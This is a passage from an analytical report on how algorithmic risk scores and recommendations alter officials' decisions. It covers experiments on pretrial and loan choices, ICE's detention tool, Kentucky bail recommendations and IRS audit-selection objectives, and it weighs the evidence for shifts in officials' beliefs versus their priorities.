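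*Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) reports experiments with staff of the World Bank and of the UK's Department for International Development. The staff, who advise governments and are expected to weigh evidence impartially, chose differently between policies depending on whether the same outcomes were described as gains or as losses. They also read a table of figures less accurately when it was about minimum wages, a subject on which they had political views, than when it was about a skin cream. Discussing a problem with colleagues seemed to reduce some of these errors, so caseworkers who talk to each other may be less prone to them than those who work alone.

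A designer who presents a prediction has to frame it somehow. "A 30% chance of missing court" and "a 70% chance of attending" describe the same defendant, but the results on gains and losses suggest that some judges would respond differently to the two statements. Still, a given rewording may have no effect. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) tested both the wording and the content of automated advice on 52,465 users of France Travail, the French public employment service. One message suggested four other occupations. Another, sent only to people whom a model had classed as pessimists, urged them to search for longer and aim for better-paid jobs in the occupation they already had in mind. Each message came in three versions, worded as direct advice, as a report of what similar job seekers do, or as a warning about common mistakes in judging one's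 chances.

The three wordings of each message had similar effects, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The message urging more effort raised weekly search time by 0.88, 0.95 and 0.86 hours. The content of the message mattered much more than the wording. Averaged over the wordings, urging more effort added 0.90 hours a week, while suggesting other occupations added 0.14 hours, which could easily be chance. The estimates were not precise enough to rule out modest differences between wordings, and the results may not apply to officials, who decide for other people rather than for themselves. Still, the trial is a reason for an agency to examine what its tool can recommend before spending much time on the phrasing.

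The French trial also suggests that advice may change people's aims without changing their beliefs. The message about effort and pay increased the lowest wage people said they would accept by 1.9%, but hardly changed their beliefs about the wages on offer. Crépon and colleagues conclude that it raised people's aspirations. Their evidence for this is stronger on effort than on pay. People who had been searching for less than ten hours a week added 1.6 hours, while those already above ten hours barely changed, as one would expect if the message had set a norm of ten hours. On pay, the effects on people with low and high wage demands were too similar to distinguish. These results come from a follow-up survey that only about a quarter of the participants completed.

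### Separating perceived risk from the weight on risk

The same ambiguity between beliefs and aims arises when an official sees a risk score. Suppose a judge who would otherwise have released a defendant detains him after seeing a score of 60%. She may have learned that he is more dangerous than she thought, without changing her priorities. Or she may already have guessed 60%, and seeing the number made danger seem more important to her and his liberty less important. In the terms used for the benefits office, the tool changed *p* in the first case and *h* in the second, and only a change in *h* could be goal drift.

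Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges to sentence defendants in invented cases, with and without a risk assessment. The assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. In an earlier experiment by Sonja Starr, 83 law students gave longer sentences to a high-risk defendant and shorter ones to a low-risk defendant. Both experiments show that scores change decisions. But Green and Chen (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that neither experiment recorded how dangerous the participants thought each defendant was. The results therefore can't separate a change in *p* from a change in *h*.

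For their experiment, Green and Chen recruited 2,685 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They analysed the 2,140 who finished and passed checks on comprehension and attention. Of these, 1,040 worked on pretrial detention and 1,100 on government home-improvement loans for people on low incomes who cannot get an affordable bank loan. Green and Chen built a tool for each task from real records of defendants and borrowers. Each tool showed a probability, rounded to the nearest 10%, that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, or that the borrower would default, but did not recommend a decision. A tutorial explained what else participants should consider, such as a defendant's liberty, and they had to pass a test on it before starting.

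Green and Chen had one group of participants estimate risk and another make decisions, because asking someone for an estimate before a decision would make them think about risk whether or not they saw a score. A quarter of participants estimated the risk of 40 people each, and the rest made 30 decisions each. Half of each group saw the tool's score. Green and Chen calculated the "perceived risk" behind each decision by averaging about 18 estimates that other participants had given for the same defendant or applicant under the same condition, with or without the score.

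They then fitted a curve linking perceived risk to the chance of a harsh decision. With *r* as the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, the log-odds of detaining a defendant (the logarithm of the chance of detention divided by the chance of release) came out as

−2.74 + 0.60*r* without the score, and −3.88 + 0.87*r* with it.

For rejecting a loan they were

−4.15 + 0.60*r* without the score, and −3.41 + 0.65*r* with it.

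In both tasks the curve itself moved, which would not happen if the tool only improved participants' estimates. Better estimates would only move a defendant along the curve, by changing how risky participants think he is.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
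| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
| 70% | 81% | 90% | 51% | 75% |

In the pretrial task, participants who saw the score were more lenient towards defendants they thought safe and harsher towards those they thought dangerous. In the loans task, they were harsher at every level of risk. Green and Chen do not know why the tasks differed. They suggest that people already think of bail as a question of risk, so the score only strengthened that habit. In the loans task, it may have led participants to give risk more weight than they otherwise would have.

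### What the shift did to detention and aid

To work out the consequences, Green and Chen simulated decisions about more than 4,000 defendants and as many loan applicants. They compared the behaviour they had observed with a hypothetical case in which the tool corrected people's estimates without changing their weights. The two figures most often quoted from the paper, 1.9% and 8.3%, are percentage-point differences from that hypothetical case, not from decisions made without a tool.

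Participants without the score thought that the average loan applicant had a 38.5% chance of defaulting. The score lowered this estimate to 24.3%, much closer to the actual default rate of 15.3% in the sample. In the simulation, better estimates with the same priorities would have reduced the rejection rate from 22.2% to 14.9%. With the shifted curve, the rate was 23.2%. If the tool had improved estimates without changing priorities, as its supporters expect, another 8.3% of applicants would have received aid.

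In the experiment, the rejection rate rose from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change small enough to be chance, because the effects of better estimates and greater caution nearly cancelled out. An agency that only compared rejections before and after introducing the tool would have noticed very little. A stable rejection rate is therefore poor evidence that an agency's priorities are stable if the tool has changed what its staff believe about applicants.

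In the pretrial simulation, the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants was 5.6 points with corrected estimates alone and 7.5 points with the shifted curve, a difference of 1.9 points. The shift lowered detention for both groups, but by less for Black defendants (3.0 points) than for white defendants (4.9 points). Whether that counts as a loss depends on how much one values equal treatment compared with having fewer people in jail, and a legislature ought to make that trade-off itself.

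Participants did not notice the change in themselves. Those who had seen the score expressed less support than the others for basing decisions on risk, and the two groups gave similar answers about how much priority a decision-maker should give risk. If officials are like them, an agency cannot find out by asking its staff whether a tool has altered their priorities.

### Whether the weights really moved

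Green and Chen call their result the first direct evidence that risk scores can change how people balance risk against other aims. The loans result supports this better than the pretrial result, but both are weakened because Green and Chen used one group's estimates to explain another group's decisions.

In the pretrial task, the curve became steeper with the score but hardly moved sideways. By the fitted equations, a typical participant was equally likely to detain or release a defendant at a perceived risk of about 46% without the score and 45% with it. The benefits office's *h* determines the same kind of threshold. Participants applied almost the same threshold more consistently, and a judge who does that has not adopted a new goal.

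Averaging could produce the same pattern. Without a score, people's estimates for the same defendant vary widely, so the average is a rough guide to what any one decision-maker believed. If the score brought individual estimates closer together, the average would become a better guide, and the curve would look steeper even if nobody's priorities had changed. Green and Chen consider a related possibility, that the score made people more confident in their estimates, but reply that participants reported no more confidence with the score than without it. They add that the practical effect would be the same, since perceived risk would still decide more cases. That is true for defendants, but the difference matters to anyone trying to find out whether an agency's goals have changed.

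The loans curve did move sideways, with the point at which a typical participant was as likely to reject as to approve falling from a perceived risk of about 69% to about 52%. Without the score, participants acted as if refusing a good borrower was a little more than twice as bad as lending to someone who would default, whereas with it they treated the two mistakes as about equally bad. That would be a large policy change for a programme set up to lend to people whom banks turn away.

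However, the people making loan decisions may never have taken in the lower estimates. Those who estimated risk could earn a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy, which gave them a good reason to follow the score, but those who made decisions had no such bonus. If the decision-makers still believed that the average applicant had nearly a 40% chance of defaulting, then their old priorities would lead them to reject about 23% of applicants, as they did, and the apparent caution comes from wrongly assuming that they believed the lower estimates.

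Green and Chen respond that the score lowered the estimated risk of 92.3% of applicants, yet made rejection more likely for almost half of them. They think it implausible that the same score would lower estimates in one group and raise them in the other. Decisions also followed the changes in estimates to some extent, so participants were not ignoring the score. But they may have used it mainly to compare the thirty applicants and reject those who looked worst, paying little attention to its level. That would explain why some applicants fared better and others worse while the total number of rejections stayed about the same. The shift in weights may be real, but it could be much smaller than 8.3 points. Asking the decision-makers for their own estimates after their last decision would help settle this, since the question could no longer affect their choices.

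Chance is an unlikely explanation, at least for the pretrial task. Green and Chen ran a pilot of it in December 2019 and repeated the pilot in May 2020, just before the main experiment. The average detention rates for the same 100 defendants correlated at 0.97 between the two pilots. But both pilots had the same design and therefore the same weaknesses, so this correlation does not help to choose between a change of priorities and the other explanations.

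### Deference and selective adherence

Other experiments have tested whether officials defer to software. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three from the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction about a person along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. If automation bias is specific to machines, people should follow the algorithm more often than the expert. The three experiments, conducted with 605 citizens, another 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants, found no evidence that they did.

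This is good evidence against the idea that people give computers special deference, at least when they first use one. It does not show whether people rely too much on advice in general, because the experiment compared two advisers, and a participant who trusted both too readily would have shown no difference. Results from other studies are also mixed. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2022) found in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* that people trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than those of human experts, even after learning that the algorithm did no better than ordinary people.

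Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for what they call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned and to doubt it otherwise. They expected algorithms to make this worse, because people might feel freer to act on a prejudice when a seemingly neutral number supported it. In the second experiment, citizens were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, but the effect was similar whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

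The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal broke. The tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality as a sign of risk, and had treated members of minorities unfairly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants also differ from other citizens in their training and job requirements, and the researchers had no group of civil servants tested before the scandal for comparison. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may wear off as people forget it.

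Selective adherence is a form of bias against a group, so it can distort an agency's decisions even if the agency's goals stay the same. The judges in Skeem and colleagues' study may have been doing something similar when the risk assessment led them to treat poor defendants more harshly and well-off ones more leniently. Or they may have learned something from the assessment about how dangerous each defendant was. It is impossible to tell which from their decisions alone.

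A person can also resist a tool's advice and still adopt its priorities. Green and Chen's participants were free to disregard the score, which did not recommend any action. If the loans result holds up, showing them a probability of default was enough to make them more cautious lenders. A test that counts how often officials agree with a tool would not detect this effect, because an official could disagree with the number and still treat the case as a question about risk.

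### Thirty decisions and a career

Green and Chen's participants spent an average of 19 minutes on the experiment. An official may use the same tool for years, and such a short experiment can't show whether the effect would grow or fade over that time. It might fade as officials learn that most people with a score of 60% turn up in court, or grow if new staff learn the job with the score in front of them and never form their own view of how much risk is acceptable.

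The participants' decisions also had no consequences for anyone. A judge who releases a defendant with a high score may see that score in the newspaper if the defendant commits a crime, while a judge who detains someone harmless will probably never find out. This gives judges a reason to be cautious that is separate from the psychological effect of seeing a number, and the experiment left it out. It also left out supervisors, appeals and caseload targets. Some of these would strengthen a tool's influence, but an appeal court that expects reasons based on the individual case could weaken it.

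Professional pride may also make officials less willing to follow the tool. Green and Chen cite fieldwork in which judges resisted risk assessments because they disliked the idea of software replacing or watching them, and judges in several American jurisdictions, including Kentucky, have often overruled recommendations to release defendants. But in other experiments, judges and financial professionals have shown many of the same framing effects as laypeople, and some of these effects were stronger in the financial professionals. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a score could shift officials' priorities too, though these results give no reason to expect a shift of the same size or even in the same direction.

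Green and Chen recommend testing a tool on laypeople first, then on professionals in a laboratory, and only then studying it in use, so that researchers can find problems before they affect anyone. They leave open whether presenting the score differently would keep people's priorities steady. In their earlier work, people made somewhat more accurate and fairer predictions when asked to write down their own estimate before seeing the tool's, while explanations and feedback did not help. This improves the estimate of *p*, but an official with an excellent estimate can still give it too much weight.

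## Natural experiments in which a tool's recommendations changed

Green and Chen's participants used a risk score for 19 minutes, but government records can show what officials do with a tool over months or years. Comparing agencies that use a tool with agencies that don't is misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways. A sudden change to an existing tool offers a better comparison. If the software starts giving different advice on a Monday, the cases that arrive that week are much like those of the week before, and the same officials decide them, so a sudden shift in their decisions is probably due to the change. Researchers call this a natural experiment because it resembles an experiment, though nobody set out to run one. It works best if nothing else that affects decisions changed on the same day, but in the two best-documented cases something else did, and the researchers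 had to deal with it.

### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain the people it arrests while their deportation cases are pending. The law requires it to detain some of them. ICE may detain the others, release them on a bond of at least $1,500 or release them without one, after judging each person's danger to the public and risk of flight. In 2013 it introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, a national tool that rates both risks as low, medium or high and combines the ratings into a recommendation. An officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

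The tool could originally recommend release or detention with or without a bond, or leave the choice to the supervisor. ICE removed the bond option in February 2015, under President Obama. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, analysed the records of people in the New York area whom ICE was free to release. Among those it detained, ICE set a bond for 1,111 people in 2013, 559 in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. Officials could still set a bond on their own initiative, but they rarely did once the tool stopped recommending it. But bonds were already becoming rarer, and the government had just announced new enforcement priorities, so the change to the tool may not have been the only cause.

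On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations as well. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) estimates that, apart from any gradual trend, releases with or without a bond fell on that date from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, yet officers overrode that advice only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. In terms of the setter model, officers could still add an option to the list, but getting it approved was harder.

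In the same update that removed the "release" recommendation, ICE cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds and changed how the tool scored flight risk. The cut in referrals could have reduced releases by itself, because a referral leaves the decision open, whereas a supervisor has to argue against a recommendation to detain in order to release someone. Hausman acknowledges that he cannot separate the effects of the new flight-risk scores and the new recommendations. The halving of releases is therefore an estimate for the whole update, and removing "release" alone could have had a smaller effect.

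Before the update, ICE officers overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never its recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no criminal court where judges followed advice to detain so closely, and suggests that ICE officers may do so because they lack a judge's independence.

In New York, officials had also begun to reject more of the tool's release recommendations before the software changed. Koulish and Evans found that supervisors' overrides for people rated a low danger to the public rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. The rate dropped quickly in June, but ICE had removed the release recommendation, so the drop alone doesn't show that officials had come to accept the tool's advice. The earlier rise does not refute Hausman's result, because a gradual change in attitudes would not by itself produce a jump on 5 June. But it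 suggests that the update pushed officials in a direction many of them were already going.

### An order from above that few people could see

The 2017 update was an instructed change. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said in a statement carried by Defense One (2018) that it had removed the release recommendation to "better align" ICE's processes with the president's executive order on border security. In a memo on carrying out the order, ICE told staff that officers would work to detain people until a final decision on their removal.

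But the instruction did not reach everyone in that form. According to The Week, an ICE field office director in Texas said in 2017 that his team looked at each case "the same way we always have" and had received no new guidelines under the new president. In February 2020, two legal organisations sued on behalf of people whom ICE's New York office was holding without bond, and ICE denied in court that it had any policy of refusing release. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed the data for the organisations. Among people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk, ICE had released or offered bond to about 47% before the update and about 4% afterwards.

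ICE replied that its officers judged every case individually. In May 2020, Judge Hellerstein wrote in *Velesaca v. Wolf* that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that a no-release policy existed, and that such a policy would conflict with immigration law, at least without public rule-making. If he was right, ICE could lawfully edit its software but could not adopt the policy that the edit helped to carry out.

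People outside the agency had little chance of noticing the changes. Reuters reported the 2017 update a year later. The removal of the bond recommendation was even less well known, and a 2018 statement quoted in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* still described the tool as able to advise on bond. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that when the two researchers requested the tool's rules in 2014, the department said it had no such records. They obtained the rules only after suing and reaching a settlement, signed the day before President Trump took office. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told The Intercept that detained people received a form stating that ICE had decided to hold them, but the form did not include their risk ratings or the tool's recommendation. The immigration judges who reviewed their detention did not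 see the tool's output either.

Supervisors inside ICE did see the ratings, but could easily misread them. From February 2015, anyone who had entered the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 received 14 points for flight risk, and 9 points were enough for a "high" rating. The date came from the government's enforcement priorities and had no particular connection with absconding, so a "high" rating might have reflected little more than when a person had entered the country.

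An earlier revision comes closer to goal drift. In January 2014 ICE headquarters changed the scores, partly to align them "with the actual Detain/Release decisions" of staff, and expected this to reduce overrides. Drug possession went from low to moderate severity, and the upper limit for a low danger rating fell from 4 points to 3. One possession conviction in the past five years was now enough to rule out a release recommendation. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based the stricter treatment of criminal records on supervisors' decisions, without evidence that people previously rated low-risk had gone on to commit crimes. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish (2019) likewise concluded from 1.4 million cases that officers' preferences explained changes to the tool.

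Headquarters approved the new scores, but if the main purpose was to reduce disagreement, it is doubtful that anyone decided how much an old drug conviction should count against a person's liberty. The supervisors' existing priorities were built into the software and applied nationally. Some of the changes favoured release, since the same revision gave more weight to family and community ties and the tool began to recommend release for people with a low danger rating and a medium flight risk.

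### Kentucky gives its judges a recommendation

ICE changed its predictions and its recommendations together, so its records cannot show how much a recommendation matters by itself. Kentucky's courts provide a better test because their formula for predicting risk stayed the same between March 2011 and June 2013. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies about 131,000 bail decisions from that period.

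Within a day of an arrest, a court employee phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and received a decision in a few minutes. The judge could set money bail, which the defendant had to post to leave jail, or not require money. A checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The employee could tell the judge the risk level, but not the points.

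A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. There was no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

The law set out a large change. About 90% of defendants were in the low or moderate groups, but judges had been sparing only 32% of all defendants money bail. Recommending leniency only for scores below 4 would have matched existing practice, but the state chose scores below 14. The legislature made this value judgement in a published law, so anyone could read the instruction behind the change.

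Albright measured the recommendation's effect in two ways. The first, differences-in-differences, compares how decisions changed for two groups. Low- and moderate-risk defendants began receiving a recommendation in June 2011, while high-risk defendants did not. Anything that made judges more lenient towards everyone should affect both groups, so subtracting the change in the high-risk group leaves an estimate of the law's effect on the others. The share spared money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about 50%.

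The second method looks only at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the first had a recommendation of leniency. The two also had different risk labels, and people just above the line were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in outcomes from the later one, a method called differences-in-discontinuities. Crossing from high to moderate risk raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 percentage points after it. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is the estimated effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with 14 points who avoided money bail.

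### Correcting for judges who had ignored the scores

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase might come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often they had heard it before, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. Both groups had the same recommendation after the law and none before it, so only the label differed. The "low" label raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who had not been hearing the level responded to it like the others, judges had used it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9) before the law.

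The 6.2-point estimate therefore includes about a fifth of the effect of being labelled moderate instead of high. Writing *L* for that label effect and *R* for the effect of the recommendation alone, both in percentage points,

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2*L*.

Albright could not observe *L* directly but could set an upper bound on it. The 6.5-point gap before the law equaled 0.8*L* plus any effect of previous felony convictions. If those convictions did not make judges more lenient, *L* was at most 8.1 points, and the recommendation alone raised leniency by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%, for defendants near the line.

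| Defendants compared | Starting share without money bail | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points (about 50%) |
| Near the moderate–high line, uncorrected | 16% | 6.2 points (about 40%) |
| Near the moderate–high line, corrected | 16% | 4.6–6.2 points (30–40%) |
| Minor charges and no risk factors | 66% | 14–15 points (about 22%) |

The corrected range understates the uncertainty. It allows for not knowing *L* but treats the 80% as known, though that figure is based on less than three months of data from before the law. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 could easily be chance. By the same arithmetic, if judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the lower limit for the recommendation's effect would be about zero.

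The last row of the table provides a check that does not rely on the 80% figure. It covers defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Any judge could see from the file that they were low-risk, so a recommendation of "low" should have added almost no information. Leniency still rose by 14 to 15 points, which is better evidence of an effect from the recommendation itself than the corrected range is.

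The law was about 150 pages long, and other parts of it could have affected bail. Albright identified one likely problem, a requirement that police issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, and excluded those offences from the data. An unnoticed provision could still have affected low-risk defendants more than high-risk ones.

### Less blame or more information

Albright proposes that a recommendation protects the judge, who can expect blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime but hardly any for detaining someone harmless. In Albright's model, a judge who wants to avoid blame sets money bail when

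*m* × *B* > *d* × *C*,

where *m* is the chance that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested if released without money bail, *B* is the blame the judge would then receive, *d* is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *C* is the cost to the judge of that detention.

Suppose *m* is 20%, *B* is 10, *d* is 50% and *C* is 3. The judge's expected loss is 2 from leniency and 1.5 from money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature has recommended leniency, the judge can share the blame with it, and *B* might fall to 6. The expected loss from leniency is then 1.2, so the judge doesn't set money bail. Neither the defendant's risk nor the judge's estimate of it has changed.

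Recommendations may instead affect decisions by giving judges information. Albright reasons that if this were their only effect, decisions in Kentucky should not have changed, because judges already knew the risk levels. That holds only if the recommendation told them nothing beyond the level. "Moderate" places a defendant above "low" but does not give a probability. A judge who thought moderate-risk defendants missed court half the time could have inferred from the state's advice that the true figure was much lower. In the notation used for the benefits office, this would change *p*, the estimated risk, but not the judge's priorities.

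This explanation is harder to apply to people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges already had good reason to consider safe, so information probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But ruling it out would not show that judges were avoiding blame. The recommendation came from a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have preferred not to explain an override, even in two words. Albright's direct evidence about blame consists of anecdotes, such as reports that New York judges told courts they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A better test would be whether recommendations have more effect on judges who are about to face an election.

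If the explanation is right, a tool can change officials' decisions without changing their beliefs or values, by changing the consequences they fear. This can bring decisions closer to an agency's official goals. Bail, for example, is legally meant to be the lowest amount that will secure appearance in court and public safety. A judge who sets it higher to avoid bad press departs from that aim, and a recommendation of leniency makes it safer for the judge to follow the law.

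The same mechanism would discourage release at ICE, where an officer who frees someone against the tool's advice takes more of the blame if the person disappears. Auditors have added to that pressure. In 2024 the department's inspector general criticised ICE staff for releasing people against the tool's recommendation without sufficient justification in 71% of sampled cases, according to HSToday. The inspector general's report, *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, also recommended that ICE make an office responsible for managing and overseeing the tool.

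### Effects that faded or failed to appear

Other studies of courts have found much smaller effects. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined the same Kentucky law using data on more than a million criminal cases. She too found that the law changed how judges set bail. But the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes wore off as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial also increased.

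Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia, which gives judges a risk assessment when they sentence people for certain felonies. For non-violent offenders, the tool is meant to identify those who could safely receive a punishment other than prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they report that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges overrode 57% of recommendations for an alternative punishment and 27% of recommendations against one, according to Hausman's summary of the study.

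Virginia's judges also kept pursuing a goal that the tool did not include. The tool gave young people high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges still treated them leniently, in keeping with a long tradition of seeing the young as less to blame. If risk scores could easily replace officials' goals with the tool's objective, one would expect it to have happened here.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial, rather than a natural experiment, in Dane County, Wisconsin, and reported it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, and a bail recommendation. In the other cases, the judge decided without them. Across 1,891 cases, providing the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.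 There were signs that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated as risky, and these effects would partly cancel out in an average.

Randomisation avoids the main weakness of the Kentucky and ICE studies, which is that something else may have changed at the same time. But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and it took place only in Dane County. A recommendation can change a decision only if it differs from what the judge would have done anyway. That was less common in Dane County, where judges were already releasing most defendants without cash bail, than in Kentucky, where the new advice contradicted most of what judges had been doing.

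### How large first effects and small lasting ones fit together

Albright and Stevenson reached such different conclusions about one law partly because they emphasised different outcomes. Albright measured whether judges required money, whereas Stevenson also measured whether defendants left jail. Many people who face money bail pay it and go home. When a judge stops requiring money from them, the decision counts as more lenient, but they would have been released anyway. A 50% increase in bail without money can therefore come with a much smaller increase in releases.

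Albright's main figures are averages over the two years after the law, and they could be the same for a steady effect as for one that began large and then shrank. The data end in June 2013, so they cannot show whether judges in later years still followed the recommendation.

The liability explanation suggests one reason the effects might fade. Judges do not know how well a recommendation will protect them from blame until something goes wrong. If a released defendant commits a serious crime and the local newspaper blames the judge anyway, other judges learn that following the recommendation protects them less than they had thought. They may also learn that nobody objects when they ignore it. Both lessons would push judges back towards their old habits, but none of these studies tested whether this happened.

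Several features of ICE would make an effect last. Its officers answer to supervisors who review every decision, while judges are independent. In New York, at least, the update also favoured what many officials already wanted to do, whereas Kentucky's law went against its judges' habits. The update also removed release from the tool's options, so an officer who wanted to release someone had to suggest it unprompted. In New York, the release rate for people rated low on both risks stayed at about 3% over the two years after the update. However, the office may have had its own no-release policy, so the low rate cannot be attributed entirely to the software.

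The tools' effects faded in Kentucky and Virginia as judges went back to their earlier habits. If the tools had changed the judges' goals, the judges would have had no reason to go back. The recommendations seem to have changed decisions for a while without changing the judges' priorities. As in the setter model, this is agenda-setting power without a lasting change of goals.

For ICE, a similar test would be to restore the release option and see whether officials used it again. Judge Hellerstein's March 2020 order could have led to such a test, because it barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, an ICE official testified eight months later that the office had made no substantive changes to comply, and it was still using the 2017 version of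 the tool.

The parties settled in 2022, but ICE continued to deny ever having had a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). By then, President Biden had revoked the executive order that the department had cited as its reason for the update. Yet between January 2024 and February 2025 the New York office released one person and offered bond to nobody, according to figures from the plaintiffs' lawyers in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). A court has since ordered ICE to draw up a plan for complying with the settlement, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

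The administration that ordered the change was out of office for most of that period. Detention that continues after the original reason for it is gone is closer to goal drift than the 2017 update was. But ICE may have been arresting people with more serious criminal records by then, and the figures do not show whether the tool, local managers or officers' habits kept the release rate so low.

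## Recalculations that swap one objective for another

Researchers can simulate a change to an agency's tool using records the agency already holds, whereas a natural experiment depends on the agency making the change. They keep the data and the budget fixed, rank the same cases by a different objective, and compare the people each ranking selects. Because the simulation doesn't affect real cases, they can try objectives that an agency would hesitate to test on the public.

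### Four returns and two audits

Suppose a tax office can audit two of four tax returns. For each return, a model estimates the chance that the taxpayer owes more than they declared, and how much they owe if so. The office knows what each audit would cost.

| Return | Chance of tax owed | Amount if owed | Cost of audit | Expected dollars | Expected dollars net of cost | Return per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
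| A | 90% | $1,000 | $100 | $900 | $800 | $9.00 |
| B | 80% | $1,500 | $100 | $1,200 | $1,100 | $12.00 |
| C | 40% | $20,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | −$1,000 | $0.89 |
| D | 30% | $50,000 | $9,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 | $1.67 |

If the office ranks the returns by probability, it audits A and B. If it ranks them by expected dollars (the probability multiplied by the amount), it audits D and C. It audits D and B if it ranks them by expected dollars minus cost, and B and A if it ranks them by expected dollars per dollar spent.

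All of these rankings use the same predictions, and a manager could describe any of them as targeting the worst cases. But auditing A and B would bring in an average of $2,100 and cost $200, while auditing D and C would bring in an average of $23,000 and cost $18,000. The audit of C loses money on average. D and C are also more likely to be innocent, since an average of 65% of audits like theirs would find nothing, compared with 15% for A and B.

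The selection also depends on whether the budget is set in dollars or in number of audits. If the office were limited to $200 rather than to two audits, it could not afford C or D and would select A and B under every objective.

An agency usually knows the outcome only for the returns it audited. If its old tool seldom picked business owners, its records can't show what audits picked by a new tool would have found among them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can address this problem because each year it also audits a random sample of taxpayers, and examiners check nearly every line of their returns. The tax studies below use about 72,000 of these audits, from 2010 to 2014. The researchers trained models on part of the sample, ranked the rest, and added up what examiners had found on the top-ranked returns. They also ranked returns by the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance.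 Comparing this "oracle" ranking with a model's helps separate the effect of an objective from the effect of bad predictions.

### From the chance of an error to its size

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used the sample to compare classification models, which estimated the chance that a return understated tax by more than $200, with regression models, which estimated the amount understated. Each model could select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate in those years.

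| Ranking | Tax found per year | Audits finding no significant error | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, similar to the IRS's traditional method | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest, by chance of an error | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Random forest, by amount | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
| Oracle, by true amount | $29.40bn | 0% | $0.33bn |

A random forest combines many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns than the simple method. As a classifier it was very accurate, but it found only half as much tax as the simple method and selected nobody from the highest-earning fifth of taxpayers. A classifier counts a $300 error the same as a $300,000 one, and errors on lower- and middle-income returns are easier to predict.

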